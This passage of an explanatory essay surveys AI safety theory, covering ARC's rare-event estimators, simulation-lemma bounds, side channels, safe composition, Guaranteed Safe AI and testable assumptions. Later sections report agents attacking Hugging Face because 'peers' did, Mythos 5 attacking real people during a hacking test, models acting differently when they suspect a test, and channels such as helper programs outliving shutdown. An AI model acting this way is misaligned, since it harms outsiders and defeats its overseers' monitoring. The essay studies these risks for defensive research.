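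The results for rare events matter most for safety. With a budget equivalent to 5,695 samples, the method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. Drawing 5,695 samples would have only about a 1% chance of producing such an event. If developers could train a network to lower an estimate like this, they might remove a dangerous behaviour that had never occurred.

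The theory also led Wu and colleagues to make two adjustments to how the algorithm handles cumulants. Without these adjustments, the error stopped shrinking as networks grew wider.

However, the guarantee covers only random weights, and training makes a network's weights very unlike random ones. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to copy another, which worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suspect that the estimates became less accurate as the weights changed. Their inputs also followed a simple, known distribution, whereas nobody has a formula for the distribution of what people type into a chatbot.

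ARC nevertheless hopes for something far more general. In its matching sampling principle, it conjectures that for every type of network and every level of precision, some "mechanistic" estimator does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that type. ARC has no exact definition of "mechanistic", but roughly it means that the estimate never relies on the assumption that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour.

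*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an overview by one of its researchers, gives an example from number theory. Each whole number up to 2<sup>30</sup> scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose you check 1,000 numbers and their scores add up to 40. Sampling assumes that the other numbers are similar, so it estimates 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimator starts by assuming that +1 and −1 are equally common and unrelated from one number to the next. The checked scores therefore give it no information about the other numbers, and it estimates 40/2<sup>30</sup>, or about 0.00000004.

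The second answer is much closer to the truth in this case, because the average does tend to zero as the range grows. But the estimator assumed without proof that the scores were unrelated. If the scores had followed some hidden pattern, its estimate could have been badly wrong. ARC replies that any such pattern would have a reason, and that someone could give that reason to the estimator as advice.

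### Watching the network form

For a trained network, the advice would describe whatever structure training has added to the weights. ARC plans to detect this structure as it forms, use it to improve an estimator, estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour with it, and train the network to reduce that estimate.

ARC has a cryptographic reason for not waiting until training is over to study a network. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way of scrambling programs so that, if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody with feasible computing power could tell which one a scrambled copy came from. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, studying the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case, but someone who had watched the scrambling would have seen the original.

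The worst case is harder to dismiss in ARC's plan because the last step trains a network to lower an estimate. This training favours weights that really are safer, but it also favours weights on which the estimator is wrong, so the estimator must stay accurate under conditions closer to an adversarial attack. Without this step, the worst case might be irrelevant, as it usually is for the simplex algorithm, because ordinary training doesn't obviously scramble anything.

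Watching training is not enough by itself, because a complete record of it can be short and still explain little. For example, AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine every weight in its network, but they don't directly show how often the network will make a particular mistake. ARC tentatively suggests supplying a series of programs that all produce the network, each longer than the last but faster to run. The method requires access to the whole training run, so it wouldn't help someone who had only downloaded the finished weights.

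According to the overview, ARC has not yet fully understood a single non-trivial example of turning structure into advice, and continued failure would be "a huge red flag". The overview describes the question of what behaviour to reward as the most neglected part of the programme. ARC would also like to detect when a network gets a good result for the wrong reasons, but nobody has stated this as a precise conjecture. For realistic inputs, ARC accepts learning from samples what people ask, because nature has not been optimised to deceive anyone, whereas a trained network might have been.

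A more basic doubt is whether every surprising regularity has a reason that anyone can find. Some true mathematical statements have no proof within a given set of axioms, and a program can behave in a way that makes sense only to someone with a secret key. ARC needs to explain only the programs that training produces, but it has not proved that training avoids the difficult cases.

Researchers who study how large networks work have meanwhile become less ambitious. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full understanding of a network's mechanisms. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that this has proved difficult and that the team now favours work likely to improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*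 (2025).

Anthropic has had more success translating a network's internal activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe a pattern of activity in words and another to reconstruct the pattern from the description. The method revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed that it was being tested but didn't say so. However, the training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, and there is no bound on how often a description will mislead. Lindsey regards tools of this kind as useful for monitoring but not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. ARC's estimators, by contrast, have proved error bounds, but only for networks with no practical use.

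Cammarata is more optimistic about mechanisms. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he offers the working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. He argues that an influential image network looked tangled mainly because of flaws in its design and in the tools used to study it. With ordinary design improvements, at least 99% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret.

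If he is right, ARC would have much better material for its advice, but it would still need to work out how the neurons behave together. The overview warns against inspecting a network one neuron at a time and declaring it safe because no single neuron can be deceptive. Deception would come from interactions between neurons, and even a complete list of what each one responds to would not give the probability that they combine to cause a disaster.

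## What a theory of implementation would have to contain

Suppose researchers could calculate from a network's weights exactly how often it would cause a disaster. Their answer would still depend on which inputs they expected, how they thought the outputs would affect the world, and whether the computer in the data centre was really running that network. A theory of implementation would have to cover these matters too. Besides a mapping that a rock could not satisfy, it would need:

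1. error bounds that still hold when the model is only approximately right
2. an account of the channels that the model leaves out
3. rules for when safe parts make a safe whole
4. a list of assumptions, each with a test that could refute it

Researchers have made a start on all four, though mostly in separate fields and for other purposes.

### Error bounds that survive approximation

An agent that plans with a slightly wrong model of the world will misjudge how well its plans will turn out. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, limits the size of the mistake. Suppose the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, the discount factor is *γ*, and the agent follows a fixed policy. Suppose also that in every situation the model puts at most a fraction *e* of the probability on the wrong next states. (This fraction is called the total variation distance.)

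Let *D* be the largest gap, in any state, between the policy's value according to the model and its true value. The current reward is the same in both, so the gap must come from later steps. Part of it arises because the model misplaces probability. No state is worth less than 0 or more than 1/(1−*γ*), so misplacing a fraction *e* changes the average by at most *e*/(1−*γ*). The rest arises because the model may misjudge the value of the next state even when it predicts that state correctly, by at most *D*. Discounting both parts by one step gives

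$$D\;\le\;\gamma\left(\frac{e}{1-\gamma}+D\right),\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad D\;\le\;\frac{\gamma e}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With *e* = 0.001 and *γ* = 0.99, the policy's value is off by at most 9.9 out of a possible 100. Raising *γ* to 0.999 makes the agent look about ten times as far ahead, but it also raises the bound to 999 out of a possible 1,000, which is too large to be useful.

The problem is partly in the proof. Lobel and Parr (2024) point out in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* that the usual argument counts another fraction *e* of the probability as misplaced at every step, so the total eventually exceeds 1. They instead track how much of the probability is still in the right place, which is at least (1−*e*)<sup>*t*</sup> after *t* steps. This lowers the two bounds to about 9.0 and 500.

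The new bound cannot be improved without more assumptions, because the lemma's worst case, a trap that the model omits, reaches it. For example, suppose a model predicts that a machine will earn 1 at every step forever, but the real machine has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking for good at each step. With *γ* = 0.999, the machine's value is 1,000 under the model, but its true value is about 500.

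Lobel and Parr's bound also allows for errors in the reward, but if the reward in any state could be completely wrong, the bound covers the whole range of possible values. A sheet of paper in front of a camera produces this kind of error, since the camera reads 1 when the intended reward may be 0, and a more accurate model of the physical world would not correct it.

### Errors under optimisation

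The lemma compares a fixed policy's value in the model with its value in reality. But agents usually choose the policy that scores best in the model. The model might overestimate the value of that policy and underestimate the value of the policy that is best in reality. Lobel and Parr show that the resulting loss can be up to twice the bound for a fixed policy, or about 18 out of 100 in the first example.

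Searching also selects for errors. Suppose an agent compares 1,000 plans that are each worth 50, using a model whose estimates are right on average but typically off by 3. The plan with the highest estimate will appear to be worth about 60, because the agent has selected the largest overestimate.

Another difficulty is that the lemma requires *e* to hold in every situation, whereas developers' tests on collected data measure average error. A model that is perfect in 999 situations out of 1,000 and completely wrong in the other, with an error of 1, has an average error of 0.001. If the mistake makes that one situation look rewarding, the agent will head for it whenever it can.

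*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that some mistakes of this kind are almost unavoidable. In the paper, a model is exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the true order is the reverse. If the agent can adjust the probabilities of its actions continuously, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies in exactly their true order, leaving aside cases where all policies are equally good. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal policies does not prevent this.

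Many of these reversals are too small to matter, so the paper also derives a safe horizon, within which no reversal can exceed a chosen size. If *e* is 0.001 and the designer can tolerate reversals of up to one unit of reward, the safe horizon is about 33 steps. Planning ten times as far with the same tolerance requires a model about 100 times as accurate. An AI agent that works on a project for weeks takes far more than 33 steps, although the limit assumes the worst case and the actual reversals may be much smaller.

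Since the lemma's dependence on the horizon is already tight, *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that improvements must come from how the model is trained. It proposes a game between the model and the policy, so that training accounts for errors the policy would exploit. This seems the right direction for alignment too. But to use any of these bounds, developers would need a reliable limit on a learned model's error in unobserved situations, which are often the ones a strong optimiser would find.

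### Channels outside the model

Even a perfect model of what a program outputs can leave out its timing or power consumption, as the attacks on Kyber showed. Micali and Reyzin, in *Physically Observable Cryptography*, wanted proofs that would cover physical leaks in general, including ones that nobody had listed. They therefore began with axioms about what any leak is like:

- Computation leaks information, and nothing else does, so data in idle memory is safe.
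- The same computation may leak different information on different computers.
- What leaks depends on which measurement the adversary chooses.
- Leakage is local, so what one operation leaks does not depend on the rest of the computer.
- An efficient algorithm could calculate whatever leaks from the computer's internal state.

The last axiom rules out leaks that solve a hard problem for the adversary. A measurement might reveal a secret number stored in the machine, but it cannot reveal the factors of a large number if the machine doesn't have them and could not feasibly find them. A cryptographer can then let the adversary choose measurements during the security game and prove that the adversary still loses. The proof covers any newly discovered channel that obeys the axioms.

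The axioms are claims about physics, so they can be false. The first axiom is false because memory chips keep their contents for a short time after losing power, and attackers have recovered keys from them. *Overcoming the Hole in the Bucket* constructs encryption and signature schemes that do not rely on this axiom. The owner regularly updates the secret key, and the schemes stay secure even if an attacker learns a constant fraction of the secret memory between updates. If a fixed 1,000-bit key leaked 100 new bits a day, the attacker would have the whole key in ten days. Updating the key prevents the attacker from simply adding up the leaks. The schemes replace an assumption about where information leaks with one about how much leaks between updates, which is easier to believe of a channel nobody has thought of.

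An AI counterpart would have to cover both information and influence, flowing into and out of the system. A system might receive cues that someone is testing it. It might affect the world through its choice among valid answers, notes that a later copy reads, a helper program that survives shutdown, or the effect of its writing on readers. An axiom that a system can affect the world only while it is running would already be false, because notes and helper programs can have effects after it stops.

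A limit on the amount of information might work better than a list of channels, but it would give less protection than it does in cryptography. An attacker with a tenth of a key may have nothing useful, whereas a system could learn from a single bit that nobody is watching, or use one to signal another copy of itself to begin a plan. Alignment researchers have no generally accepted axioms of this sort.

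### When safe parts make a safe whole

Engineers often combine parts by giving each one a contract, which describes what the part guarantees and what it needs from the others. In a delivery vehicle, for example, the contracts might require the controller to keep the speed below 50 kilometres an hour. Below that speed, the camera system must report every stationary obstacle within 60 metres, and the brakes must stop the vehicle within 40 metres of a report. Together these contracts imply that the vehicle never hits a stationary obstacle, and a different team can check each one.

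*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) recommends this approach but points out that many AI components have no formal specification. For instance, nobody can write down precisely what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. The paper suggests specifying safety for the whole vehicle and using software to infer what each component must contribute. That tells engineers what the camera system must do, though they still have to show that it meets this requirement.

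Redundancy can lower the reliability each part needs, as long as the parts fail independently. If two monitors each miss one attack in 1,000 and fail independently, only one attack in a million gets past both. But if a tenth of the attacks that get past one also get past the other, one in 10,000 gets past both, which is 100 times as many. Two monitors built from similar language models could easily overlap that much in the attacks they miss.

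*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) states that alignment does not compose, meaning that a system of aligned agents need not itself be aligned. In one study it cites, organisations of AI agents met business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria, although the models had been through the same kind of ethical training. In another, agents drifted from the opinion each held by default to the opposite one because they conformed to one another. Großmann concedes that none of the studies established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned initially, so they don't quite show that aligned agents can form a misaligned system.

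An incident at OpenAI shows how this might happen in practice. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face while working on a task. According to an investigation by the evaluation group METR, which Großmann quotes, the agents recognised that nobody had intended the attack and went ahead anyway. One of them reasoned that its task was impossible and added "peers doing it. We should continue". A test of that agent alone could not have included this reason for misbehaving.

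Some failures of composition happen without any bad behaviour. Two data centres that each keep a promise to draw no more than 60% of a power line's capacity can still overload it together. Similarly, several harmless answers can add up to dangerous instructions. In both cases the harm depends on the total, so constraining each part separately may not prevent it.

Cryptographers solved the same problem by changing the definition of security. Canetti's definition requires a protocol to stay secure in every possible environment, including one where many other protocols are running. Großmann's evidence therefore counts against definitions of alignment that cover only a system in isolation, but it doesn't show that every definition must fail. A system could follow a rule such as "never transfer money without the owner's approval" whatever other agents do. It is much harder to see how it could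 follow "never contribute to a bad outcome", because the outcome also depends on the other agents.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Guaranteed Safe AI, proposed by Dalrymple and colleagues, is the fullest attempt to put such pieces together. It has three components and does not require anyone to understand the network inside the AI. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least a bound on the probability that it fails to.

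Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide. World models range from none, through an opaque learned simulator, to models audited by experts or derived from the laws of physics. Verifiers range from informal testing to proofs short enough for a person to read. Human behaviour is too complicated to predict, so the world model can list things people might do, and the verifier must show that the system is safe in every case. A longer list makes the guarantee more believable but makes it harder for the system to do anything useful. For example, a car that had to allow for pedestrians leaping out at any moment would have to drive very slowly.

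The specification must be one that a system can satisfy completely. Once the system has done so, searching for a higher score gains nothing, which should reduce the pressure to exploit errors in the world model.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model, as a calculation in a footnote shows. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a plan that is safe according to the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1−*ε*)<sup>*n*</sup> over *n* steps. If *ε* is 0.001, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. A 99.9% guarantee over a million steps would require an *ε* of about one in a billion, and that bound on the error would have to hold along whatever path the AI chose.

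In *limitations on formal verification for ai safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to check that the lander's software would not fail because of bugs, but this proved nothing about whether the rover would land safely. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and by one analysis software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

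Dickson also doubts that anyone can build the necessary world models or collect the data to run them. He thinks that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A speaker in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* says that such proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

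A commenter replies that Dickson is attacking a straw man. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This doesn't require simulating bodies, because the machine could compare each order with a list. The correction is fair, but the narrower guarantee would not cover a new pathogen, which would not be on the list. Proponents also argue that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, since they can design new ones to be easy to verify. That helps with proving what a system does, but less with proving that nothing it does will cause harm elsewhere, because that depends on systems that somebody else designed.

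Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model. They answer that a model can include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model yields a weak guarantee instead of a false one. They add that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes these explicit. Both points are reasonable. They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because such an AI needs to understand only the plan it has chosen and can correct its course along the way, whereas a verifier has to rule out every harmful plan in advance.

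Großmann accepts that Guaranteed Safe AI offers a different route to safety but objects that its guarantees are conditional on the specification and the world model. The facts that matter may not exist yet. For example, an AI might help a drug company improve a protein interaction that is harmless today, and a pathogen that relies on a similar interaction might emerge later. Deploying a system can also make its world model less accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves note that once people get used to self-driving cars, they may drive more aggressively around them.

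As a partial remedy, their design for such a car includes monitors that check during the journey whether the world model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, a backup system with weaker assumptions takes over. A car can usually pull over and stop, but the remedy is less useful for an AI that has already sent a design to a laboratory or released a program, since stopping would not undo what it had done.

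Dickson's last objection bears most directly on implementation. Even if a proof about a machine is correct, a buyer can't easily check that the machine they have is the one in the proof. Checking is harder still for someone using a chatbot over the internet. Dickson concludes that such guarantees would require continuous physical inspection. Dalrymple and colleagues propose building up from simple, verified hardware that reveals tampering and erases its secret keys if someone tampers with it. That could establish which program is running, but not what a learned network inside the program will do.

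One way round that problem is to replace the network. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes software that analysed a trained network and wrote Python code for the algorithm the network had learned. Researchers then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, not only those in the training data. The method suits addition because everyone agrees on what a correct sum is. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* also favours verified tools, but expects systems restricted to such tools to lose out to generally capable AI.

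Guaranteed Safe AI therefore looks most promising for narrow systems, where engineers can specify the harm and limit what the surroundings can do. For an AI that talks to millions of people, the approach's main benefit for now is probably showing which assumptions a guarantee would need.

### Tests that could refute an assumption

An explicit assumption is much more useful if people can say what would prove it wrong. Here are four that an argument for an AI system's safety might rely on:

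| Assumption | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| The world model is wrong in at most one step in 1,000 | 25 or more errors in 10,000 randomly chosen steps |
| Two monitors fail independently | They miss the same attacks much more often than their separate rates predict |
| The system has no channels beyond those listed | A team trying to get a message past the controls succeeds |
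| The system behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test | Its behaviour changes when researchers strengthen or weaken the suspicion |

If the first assumption were true, 25 or more errors would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 such tests. But random steps would provide little evidence about the unusual situations an optimiser might seek out, so testers would also have to search for errors deliberately.

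The last assumption affects nearly all the others, because a model that recognises a test can undermine it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the institute's pre-release tests indicate a weakening of several properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour. Suppose a model suspected a test in 96% of test cases, and misbehaved 5% of the time when it didn't suspect one and never when it did. Testers would see misbehaviour in only 0.2% of cases, and would underestimate the risk in ordinary use by a factor of 25.

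But a model can suspect it is being tested without acting differently. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where the suspicion did affect its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that test awareness appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 32% of those for the earlier Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the choices changed. Without one, readers can't tell whether the audit made the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

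In July 2026, during a UK AISI test of hacking ability, an earlier model, Mythos 5, attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it believes the situation is simulated.

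Proofs, by contrast, are becoming much easier to obtain. Computers can check very long ones, and AI can now find new ones. Resolution gives the example of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which frontier AI models recently helped to disprove. The underlying problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946, can be stated in one sentence: among a given number of points on a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Nobody has a comparable statement of what it means for a general-purpose AI system to be safe, so even if a machine could prove almost anything, we would not yet know which theorem to give it.

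Good definitions and well-tested assumptions are therefore scarcer than proofs. Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that today's models lack the best researchers' judgement about which theorems are worth proving. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI can still help people choose by searching for cases where two proposed specifications disagree, so that a person can judge a concrete example instead of comparing two formulas.
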